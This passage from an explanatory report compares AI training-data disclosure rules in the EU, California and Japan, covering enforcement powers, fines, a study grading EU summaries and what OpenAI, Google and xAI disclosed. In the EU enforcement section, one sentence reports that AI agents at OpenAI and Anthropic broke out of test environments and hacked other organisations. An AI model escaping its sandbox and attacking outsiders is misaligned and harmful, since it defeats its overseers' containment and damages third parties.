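If xAI wins its current appeal, the ruling would at most block enforcement while the lawsuit continues. The block might protect only xAI, because in 2025 the Supreme Court sharply limited judges' power to stop the government from enforcing a policy against people who aren't part of the case.

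None of these outcomes would change the Japanese code or the EU summary, because the US Constitution doesn't limit what foreign governments can ask of companies in their own markets. The Japanese code doesn't force anyone to reveal a secret. If xAI objects to the EU template, it will need an argument under EU law.

The rules affect each other because information published in one place is no longer secret anywhere. If xAI lists a domain name in an EU summary, it can't claim in California that its use of that domain is a trade secret. It could still claim that its licensors' names are secret, because the EU lets it leave them out. If a court struck down AB 2013, rights holders in Japan and Europe would also lose a source of information, since a company's California page may be the only one of the three disclosures that names the broker or publisher it bought data from.

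## What happens when a company discloses too little

Suppose a company releases a chatbot to the public in Japan, the EU and California in April 2026. The chatbot runs on a new general-purpose model that the company trained on text from 2 million domains, photographs from a broker and its users' conversations. The company's only disclosure is one paragraph on its website, where it says that it used "public, licensed and user data", that its crawler follows industry standards, and that further details are confidential.

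The paragraph is accurate but almost useless to a rights holder. Her options depend on where she complains.

### The European Union

The company has clearly broken the EU rule because it didn't use the template. A more careful company could fill in every section of the template and still be evasive, for example by writing "a wide range of public websites" instead of listing the 200,000 domain names.

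The AI Office has been able to act against both companies since 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's notice on the template, the office may check whether a company has filled it in correctly and request corrections.

The AI Office could ask how much content the company kept from each domain and work out which domains belong on the list, but it wouldn't look for a particular novel or decide whether the company was allowed to copy it. A novelist who complains might eventually see the list. She wouldn't see the company's answers to the AI Office, because the AI Act requires officials to keep such information confidential. To get compensation, she would have to sue under copyright law.

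The AI Office has launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler. The whistleblower tool may be more useful in a case like this, because an engineer at the company knows whether the company has the domain figures, while an outsider can see only that the list is missing. Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data* notes that the Commission can also act on alerts from a panel of independent scientists, but those alerts mainly concern serious risks from powerful models and are unlikely to start a case over a missing list.

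#### From a request to a fine

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office's three main powers as steps of increasing severity. The Commission can back them up with fines.

| Article | What officials can do | Likely use in this case |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Get the company's figures for each domain |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access that can include source code | Very little, since a model doesn't contain a list of its sources |
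| 93 | Require the company to comply or, in extreme cases, to withdraw the model | Order a corrected summary |
| 101 | Fine the company | Punish the poor summary, or a failure to cooperate |

The AI Office would probably start with a request for information. Christoph notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that haven't signed the EU's code of practice can expect more of these requests than signatories. A company must answer a formal request. If it doesn't, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not replying, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A misleading answer can also lead to a fine.

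Before it fines the company, the Commission has to share its preliminary findings, hear the company's defence, and find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Intent or negligence would be easy to show if the company had still left out the list after two written requests. The company could challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

#### How large the fine could be

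The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |

Under the EU AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose AI model that discloses too little about its training data can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore a larger share of turnover for companies with a turnover below €500 million than for bigger ones. Because the calculation uses worldwide turnover, having few European customers doesn't lower the maximum for an American company.

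The actual fine could be much lower, because the Commission has to consider how serious the failure was and how long it lasted. A company that corrects its summary quickly has a good argument for a small fine or none.

The threat of a fine might not be enough to make a large company publish its list. If the company with a turnover of €2 billion sees a 1% chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost is

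0.01 × €60 million = €600,000,

which may be less than it thinks the secrecy is worth. But paying the fine doesn't end the duty to publish, so the company would only be buying time. That makes the power to order a corrected summary at least as important as the fine.

#### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office's first formal requests, in August 2026, covered copyright as well as safety. According to Euractiv, officials asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Commissioner Virkkunen said officials had contacted companies that hadn't published the training-data form or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright, but she didn't name them. *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a report on a Ukrainian news site, gives the same figure for the safety and copyright requests together, so the number asked about copyright may be smaller.

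Missing forms are an obvious place to start because officials can notice them without seeing private records. Earlier that month, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 published summaries and estimated that 20 more were due. The company that posted only a paragraph could therefore expect a letter sooner than the one with a half-empty form.

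By early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have gone beyond requests for information in any case about a training summary. That is only three months after the first requests, and such cases can take years. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. The AI Office may also be short of staff. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

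A separate inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic has attracted more attention. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission sent the two companies requests for information about this in October and may open formal investigations in December or January. Those investigations would cover how the companies assessed and reduced risks, so a fine would not show whether their training summaries were good enough.

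### California

AB 2013 doesn't set a penalty or name an agency to enforce it. Sokhansanj expects enforcement to go through California's Unfair Competition Law, most likely at the attorney general's discretion. That law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Courts generally treat a breach of another law as "unlawful" even if the other law has no penalty of its own, so the attorney general could sue a company for failing to follow AB 2013.

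The attorney general would have a fairly easy case against the company, because its paragraph omits things that even a short summary has to cover, such as the number of data points and the dates of collection. A case against a company that had answered all twelve items briefly would be harder, because AB 2013 doesn't define how detailed a "high-level summary" must be.

If the state won, the court could order the company to publish proper documentation. It could also impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation.

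#### What counts as one violation

The size of the penalty depends mostly on how the court counts violations. Neither law specifies how to count them when a web page leaves out information.

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The inadequate page | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each of the twelve items, if all are inadequate | 12 | $30,000 |
| Each day for a year | 365 | $912,500 |
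| Each of a million Californian users | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

A court can count many violations in a single case. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted the company's misleading communications individually under this law and the state's false advertising law, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each.

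But those communications concerned the risks of a medical implant, and a court would be very unlikely to treat a vague page about training data as equally serious. Judges have to consider how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, and what assets the company has, and the US Constitution forbids grossly excessive fines. A large company would probably worry more about having to disclose its sources than about the penalty.

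#### Who else could sue

District attorneys and the city attorneys of California's largest cities can also seek civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, so the company could face a suit even if the attorney general doesn't bring one.

Private parties can sue too, but only if they lost money or property because of the violation. If they win, they can get their own money back and a court order against the company, but not damages or civil penalties.

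This rules out most of the people who care about training data. Someone who uses the chatbot for free hasn't lost any money. An illustrator may have lost commissions to AI-generated pictures, but the company would reply that the missing information didn't cause that loss. It would also argue that federal copyright law, which overrides some state claims, already covers her real complaint.

A paying customer has a better chance of winning a lawsuit, particularly if the company published something false. Suppose a design studio subscribed because the company's page said it had licensed all its images. If the company had scraped them instead, the studio could argue that it wouldn't have paid had it known. The invented company's vague paragraph makes such a lawsuit harder to win, because customers would struggle to show that they relied on information the company never gave them.

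#### Enforcement so far

When Sokhansanj wrote in January 2026, the attorney general had not issued guidance on AB 2013 or begun to enforce it. The best-known case about the law, *X.AI v. Bonta*, is a suit by the company against the state, not an enforcement action.

#### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that part.

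In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also required the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that force AI developers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment. xAI has made a similar argument against AB 2013, so the law is an obvious candidate for a federal challenge.

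An executive order can't repeal a state law. The company still has to comply with AB 2013 unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

### Japan

In Japan, the company can notify the Cabinet Office and get onto the public list with its one-paragraph disclosure, because officials don't review what companies disclose. The code has no penalty, and a company that never accepts it stays off the list.

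A false statement is riskier because Japan's law on misleading representations lets the Consumer Affairs Agency act against companies that make a product look much better to consumers than it is. If the company advertised that it had trained only on licensed pictures when it hadn't, that law might apply even though the code itself isn't legally binding. The Cabinet Office also added a sentence to the code clarifying that the code doesn't limit procedures under other laws, so accepting it gives a company no protection in court.

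#### Customers and government contracts

The code has no penalties, so it depends on customers who can take their business elsewhere. A publisher choosing an AI writing tool, for example, could refuse to buy from any company that isn't on the list. But the list alone won't help much, because it also includes companies that give evasive answers. The publisher has to read each company's page and ask the company about any gaps.

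Government contracts could create stronger pressure. A ministry that wants a chatbot could require bidders to have accepted the code, or give extra points for complete disclosures. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the expert panel's August 2026 meeting, Yosuke Okada, the chief executive of ABEJA, asked the government to make sure that the code didn't become an excessive burden in public tenders or in reviews of companies that want to list on the stock exchange. The secretariat didn't respond to this point at the meeting.

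His concern is reasonable, because a start-up that can't bid for public work without accepting the code has little real choice. For rights holders, though, such a bidding requirement is one of the few ways to make a voluntary code matter to companies that don't care about their reputation with artists. A ministry would need to judge the quality of the disclosures, because if it only required acceptance, a company could qualify with a single vague paragraph.

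#### The plan to add penalties to the AI law

On 27 November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill to amend the AI Promotion Act. The Act already lets the government investigate AI companies and give them guidance, but those powers are widely considered weak. The bill would strengthen them and add penalties, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. The government wants to finalise the bill soon and submit it to the Diet, Japan's parliament.

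The bill seems unlikely to help someone who wants to know what a model was trained on. The news report doesn't mention training data or the code, and the only new duty it describes is for providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. The stronger investigative powers might help indirectly if the final wording attached penalties to investigations of every kind. Officials could then perhaps use them to get answers from a company accused of infringing copyright, though those answers might go only to the government.

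The bill makes the threat of later legislation more believable. Japan passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025 without penalties, and a year and a half later it plans to add some. A company that refuses to follow the intellectual property code can't assume the code will stay voluntary. However, the rise in cyberattacks prompted this change, and the government may not respond as quickly to complaints from illustrators and publishers.

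### Is the Japanese code toothless?

Critics attacked the code for its lack of penalties as soon as the panel approved it. In *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026), the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, called the code a gutted regulation that strongly reflected AI companies' wishes, and pointed out that all three principles exempt sensitive information from disclosure. According to Amber V's *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (2026), many Japanese internet users welcomed the attempt to protect creators but doubted that big foreign companies would comply.

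The doubts about foreign companies were partly right. Google accepted the code, but it got onto the official list while declining to answer questions about individual web addresses. The code is even weaker against companies that never accept it, because they don't have to publish an explanation.

The EU's experience also supports the critics. The duty to publish a summary applied for a year before the AI Office could enforce it, and AIAL found that many more companies had published by the time enforcement began. Other factors, such as new model releases, may have contributed, but the timing suggests that companies take a duty more seriously when a regulator can fine them. This fits Fukui's argument that the EU's voluntary code of practice works because it is backed by the AI Act's fines.

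The best argument for starting with a voluntary code is that nobody yet knows exactly what to require. Okumura said at the August meeting that AI companies and the people affected by their products were both unsure what information companies should provide, and that the code gave them a starting point the government could improve gradually. Several members at the meeting found the code's exclusions hard to follow, which gives this view some support. Such unclear wording is tolerable while the code is voluntary, but would be a serious problem in a law that fined companies for misreading it.

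California's law is binding but doesn't specify how much detail companies must disclose about their training data, which is partly why xAI sued the state. The EU avoided some of this ambiguity by issuing a detailed form, but took about a year after the AI Act entered into force to produce it.

A voluntary code is also easier to revise. The Cabinet Office can issue a new version when it learns something, while changing a statute usually takes much longer. In the EU, the Commission is reviewing whether rights holders have adequate access to information about training data, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026). The review began in May 2026 and may lead to a proposal in early 2027, which the European Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate.

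These are good reasons to start with a voluntary code, but they don't justify keeping it voluntary if companies won't answer. Atsushi Okada, the lawyer on the panel, supported the code as a first step despite his doubts about voluntary answers. He asked the government to check often how the code was working and to update it promptly, and the secretariat agreed.

The government would have to collect evidence that its listing process doesn't produce in order to make that promise meaningful. It could ask companies each year how many questions they received about web addresses, how many they answered and why they refused the rest. A law would add little if most large developers were answering, but if they were mostly refusing on trade secret grounds, the government would have a strong case for making at least part of the code compulsory. It could start with the names of crawlers and public datasets,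 which are easy to define and rarely secret.

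## How to judge the disclosures published so far

By the autumn of 2026, companies had published enough disclosures for outsiders to judge them. The practical tests are whether a rights holder can:

- find the document
- learn whether the company used a given website
- compare two companies
- detect a false statement.

The large AI companies do worst on the second test. Their EU summaries don't list the websites they crawled, although the EU template requires them to. Neither AB 2013 nor the Japanese code calls for such a list.

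### The first study of EU summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) is the first systematic assessment of EU summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin. Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the study.

In January 2026, researchers looked for EU training-data summaries using search engines and AI search tools, and checked companies' model pages, legal pages and technical reports by hand. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They then used an index of open-source models and found four, all from smaller organisations. They also included a file that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model because its structure resembled the EU template, though Microsoft hadn't labelled it as an EU summary.

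Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) complained in December that OpenAI and Google had released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with only very brief descriptions of their training data. In January 2026, when the duty had applied to new models for five months, the two companies told the news site Euractiv that they were working on understanding the requirements. This was a weak excuse, since a volunteer-style project like Poland's SpeakLeash had managed to fill in the form.

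The researchers scored each document on 242 points. Each point covers one piece of information, so a company's name and its contact details count separately. An answer earns 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not, and the researchers multiply this by a weight that reflects how important the information is. Each point belongs to one of six qualities, which they chose from research on technical documentation:

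- **Transparency:** clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness.
- **Usefulness:** accessibility and comprehension.

| Summary | Transparency | Usefulness | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) | Some irrelevant text |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) | No contact details for the company itself; no version information |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) | Missing field on synthetic data; hard to save a copy |
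| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) | Sends readers to research papers for its public datasets |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) | Missing sections; irrelevant answers |

One field of the Phi-4 file is for stating whether Microsoft trained on public data. Microsoft wrote there that it follows the laws on personal information.

The scores measure how well a company filled in the form, not how much a rights holder learns from it. Bria scored 100% for transparency in six of the eight parts, but it trained only on licensed data, and the form requires companies to disclose very little about such data. A photographer could read Bria's summary and still not know whether her agency had licensed her pictures to the company.

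A low grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law either, because the researchers counted the form's optional fields as mandatory, to reward companies that volunteer more information. They also judged "correctness" from the documents, without access to the training data.

The method has some smaller problems. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the result, so the scores aren't two independent judgements. Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the method with rights holders, companies or regulators. Their totals also don't match the simple average across the eight parts that they describe, which would give Bria about 93% for transparency instead of 87%. None of this changes the main result, because the gap between Phi-4 and the other four is very large.

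### Who has published in the EU since then

The AI Accountability Lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries by the autumn, up from 39 on 7 August. The lab had graded 64 of them.

| Company | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | B+ to A | A+ |
| NVIDIA | C+ to B | C+ |
| Amazon | C+ | C+ |
| Google | C+ | C |
| xAI | C to C+ | C |
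| OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | C to C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | C | C |
| Meta | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | D to C+ | F to C |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The rise from 39 to 80 overstates the improvement. Of the 16 summaries still awaiting a grade, 12 are Microsoft's, and some cover small models from 2023 that don't need a summary before August 2027, if at all. But more companies are publishing summaries. In early August, AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. The tracker now also lists summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

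Small and open-source developers still get the best grades, as they did in March, when the study's researchers wrote *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) for Tech Policy Press. These developers may be more willing to share. They also have an easier task, because a project that trained mostly on well-known public datasets can name those datasets without revealing much to competitors.

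The tracker lists 46 models that the lab believes need a summary but don't have one, including 14 from Google. This number is probably too high. For example, the list includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google names in its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family. The lab tends to treat such versions as separate models, whereas the European Commission generally treats everything a company builds on one pre-training run as the same model.

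The lab's criticism of family-wide summaries is still fair. Google's summary covers at least eight models, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and gives January 2025 as the knowledge cut-off for Gemini 3 Pro. Google says it "may periodically update models after this date", so a reader can't tell what data it added for the later ones. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, and AIAL found that these often differ in important ways.

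### What three large companies put on the EU form

The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) and SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). The last is an August update for Grok 4.6, which the company issued after changing its name from xAI. The table does not use the July version, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

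| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 Pro family | Grok 4.5 and 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of summary | A day before the model's launch | About seven months after launch | The day Grok 4.6 launched |
| Large public datasets named | Common Crawl | None | None |
| Crawler | GPTBot | A link to a list | "xAI Web Crawler" |
| Crawled websites named | None | None | The social network X |
| Collection period for crawled data | About March 2013 to May 2026 | Only the January 2025 cut-off | January 2024 to June 2026 |
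| User data | ChatGPT and Codex | Google products, such as Gemini Apps | Grok |
| Models that made synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | The Gemini 3 family and unnamed others | Grok 4.3 and unnamed others |

#### Finding the document

OpenAI and xAI published these summaries on time, but some summaries can be hard to find. OpenAI links to its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act, and AIAL complains that they aren't with the models' documentation. AIAL found the pages used by Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident.

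The EU has no official register, so the lab's tracker is the best place for a rights holder to start. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the AI Office set up a central portal, with an online form that guides companies through each field. The portal would also let officials see at once which summaries were missing.

#### Learning whether a site was used

A site owner can't learn this from any of the three disclosures. In the field for domain names, OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". Google lists educational, government, legal and research sites. xAI gave only categories in July. In August it added X, but this reveals little because xAI runs X.

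The field calls for a "summary" of the most relevant domain names, which the European Commission specifies as the top 10% of domains for large firms. Companies would therefore have a poor argument if they claimed that a list of categories is a summary. No company seems to have complied, since AIAL found none in August that had named the specific sites it crawled.

OpenAI's mention of Common Crawl is more useful, because anyone can search that archive for their own pages. But Common Crawl publishes its archive in dated releases, and OpenAI doesn't specify which ones it used, so a newspaper would have to search all of them. AIAL found the same omission in most summaries that mention the archive.

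Site owners can at least use the crawler information to block future collection. OpenAI publishes GPTBot's IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet), so an owner can check that a crawler using the name GPTBot comes from OpenAI. "xAI Web Crawler" is less helpful because it reads like a description and may not be the name the crawler sends to websites. In August, AIAL found that Mistral hadn't named its crawlers.

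#### Comparing two companies

The form has the same fields for every company, but the large companies' answers are often too similar to show how their data differs. OpenAI and xAI both ticked the largest size range for text, images, audio and video. They described the languages in their data with an identical sentence, which gives little information about either company's data. Their lists of crawled sites also name nearly the same six categories in nearly the same order. One company may have borrowed from the other, or both may have used the same outside advice.

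In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard ran into this problem when collecting the summaries into one dataset, and concluded that the exercise revealed more about the state of the regulation than about the models. Size ranges, cut-off dates and yes-or-no answers fit easily into a spreadsheet, but they are the least specific parts of the form.

Even the yes-or-no answers need careful reading. OpenAI said it had not trained GPT-6 Astra on people's interactions with "the AI model", but had trained it on interactions with its other services, including ChatGPT. This makes sense if "the AI model" means GPT-6 Astra, which the public hadn't used yet. But a ChatGPT user who read only the first answer could wrongly conclude that OpenAI hadn't trained the model on ChatGPT conversations. When asked whether it had commercial licences from rights holders, OpenAI added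 a box marked "Other" instead of choosing yes or no, and described "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives.

#### Detecting a false statement

Readers can find possible mistakes by comparing a company's documents. OpenAI's crawling period starts in about March 2013, nearly three years before the company existed, but on its California page OpenAI dates the start of its data collection to about 2018. The earlier date may come from an archive that someone else collected, though the form has a separate part for such archives. An outsider can't tell whether either date is wrong.

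Vague statements are much harder to disprove. OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" automated filters and keyword rules, which would be true even if it had used neither for this model. AIAL noticed similar wording from Microsoft. A rights holder who reads "may" should ask the company which measures it used.

Comparing a disclosure with its earlier versions also helps. In July, xAI listed photographs, visual art and infographics as examples of the images it had used. In August, it dropped photographs from the list. This may be only an editing change, since both lists are introduced by "for example", but a photographer who saw only the newer version wouldn't know to ask whether their work was used. According to the Cabinet Office, one commenter in Japan's public consultation wanted a way to deal with false declarations, such as checking the history of corrections,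 which would also reveal changes like xAI's.

### The California pages

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has fewer than 300 words and covers every generative AI system that OpenAI offers to the public in California.

| Item in AB 2013 | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers; no names |
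| Purpose | To help its systems "better understand human language and the world" |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Intellectual property | Some data may be under copyright, and some is in the public domain |
| Purchase or licence | No direct answer; mentions partnerships |
| Personal information | Some data may include it |
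| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
| Cleaning | "A variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy |
| Collection period | Since about 2018, and continuing |
| First use | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI's disclosure page touches on almost everything in the statute, but a consumer would learn very little from it. Its answers on copyright and personal information could describe any large chatbot. It also doesn't distinguish between OpenAI's products, so it can't help someone choose between them. The law doesn't require the page's most practical sentence, which tells users that they can refuse to have their content used for training.

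OpenAI's weakest answer is on purchases and licences, because "data that we partner with third parties to access" could describe a licence, a purchase or a free exchange. The date it gives for first use is also odd, because it published GPT-3, a model trained largely on web text, in 2020. OpenAI may have meant only the systems that AB 2013 covers, but it doesn't say so.

Anthropic's page is similar. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that both companies described their data broadly and left out details of particular datasets. *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, from the critical newsletter Model Republic, mockingly summarized Anthropic's answer on sources as the internet plus data that people sell it. It argued that the public would want to know, for example, whether a company had trained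 on YouTube videos, people's emails or the pirate library Anna's Archive.

These are good examples of what "sources" could mean to an ordinary reader. But under the narrow reading of AB 2013, general categories are enough, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages may set the standard for other companies. A company that named its suppliers when those two don't would give competitors information for no obvious legal benefit.

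### The first disclosures in Japan

Japan does best on the first test, because the Cabinet Office's list links to each listed company's disclosures. On 27 October the list included only the five companies that notified on the first day, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta weren't among them. Others may have joined since.

According to 春夏冬, Google explained the items under Principle 1 for all the generative AI models and services it offers the public in Japan. It pointed readers to its public list of crawlers and to Google-Extended, its opt-out setting for training. SB Intuitions tied its acceptance to named products, such as the Sarashina3 series. Naming products is more useful to a reader who wants to know about one model, because a company may train a small translation model and a large chatbot on different material.

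ABEJA's disclosure shows that information disclosed under a voluntary code can sometimes be more useful than information disclosed under a binding one. The company had led eleven firms in criticising the draft code, yet it notified the government on the first day. Part of its training data is public, so a site owner can search that part, which is far better evidence than a list of categories. This has little to do with the code, which doesn't require companies to publish any data.

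The Japanese disclosures are hardest to judge on the last test. Because officials don't review them, outsiders would probably discover a false statement only through a lawsuit, a former employee or a contradiction with something else the company published.

### The same company under different rules

Comparing what one company published in different places is the best way to see whether binding rules change what companies disclose, and OpenAI is the clearest example.

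| | EU summary for GPT-6 Astra | California page |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Seven pages | Under 300 words |
| Models covered | One, and later releases based on it | All its public systems |
| Amount of text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Trillions of tokens, for all kinds of data together |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl and unnamed others | None named |
| Crawlers | GPTBot | None named |
| Source of user data | ChatGPT and Codex | "Our users" |
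| Models that made synthetic data | Three named | None named |
| Copyright opt-outs | Respects robots.txt | Not mentioned |
| Personal information | Filters to reduce it | May be present, despite steps to reduce it |

OpenAI disclosed much more in the EU than in California, although both laws are binding. Part of the reason must be that the EU's form has a box for the crawler's name, which a company will usually fill in. California's AB 2013 has no such form and doesn't require companies to mention crawlers, so they can leave them out. The threat of a fine may also have helped, but the EU has both the form and the fines, so their effects can't be separated here.

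The dates suggest that the threat of enforcement mattered, because OpenAI and Google published nothing for months while the duty applied but could not yet be enforced. OpenAI owed a summary for GPT-5.2 as soon as it released the model in December 2025, but *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office could start enforcing the rule. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro also appeared that month.

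Enforcement hasn't yet improved the documents much. The AI Accountability Lab gave OpenAI's September summary for GPT-6 Astra the same grades as the two from July, C+ and D+. The September summary may have come too soon to show an effect, because OpenAI finished it only nine days after the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Microsoft's grades rose from D and F for Phi-4 to C+ and C for several newer models, but it had the most room to improve.

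xAI is an interesting case because it is filling in the EU form while arguing in its California lawsuit that the sources and sizes of its datasets are trade secrets. Its EU summary gives a size range for each kind of data and reveals that it trained on X posts and, for Grok 4.6, on anonymised records of how people work in the coding tool Cursor. These facts are general, so they don't disprove its claim about more detailed information. But if California adopted the EU's size ranges, xAI could hardly argue that ticking the same boxes again would destroy a secret.

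Google's disclosures provide the only direct comparison between Japan's voluntary code and the EU's binding rule. So far, the binding rule has not led Google to disclose more of the information that site owners most want. Google lists its crawlers and Google-Extended in both places. It refused to answer questions about individual web addresses in Japan, and it left domain names out of its EU summary even though the form requires them.

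The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which Google published voluntarily before its EU summary, describes removing duplicates, honouring robots.txt and filtering for safety. Google reused the description almost word for word in the EU summary, though the wording there is slightly less definite. The model card states that the process "involves" filtering harmful content case by case, while the EU summary states only that it "may" involve such filtering.

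These comparisons cover three companies, and the Japanese disclosures are only weeks old. The comparisons also rely on the companies' own descriptions of their training data, which may differ from the data they used. If Google or OpenAI answers the AI Office's requests by adding a list of domains, the case for binding rules will look much stronger, and site owners will be able to check the list against their own server logs.
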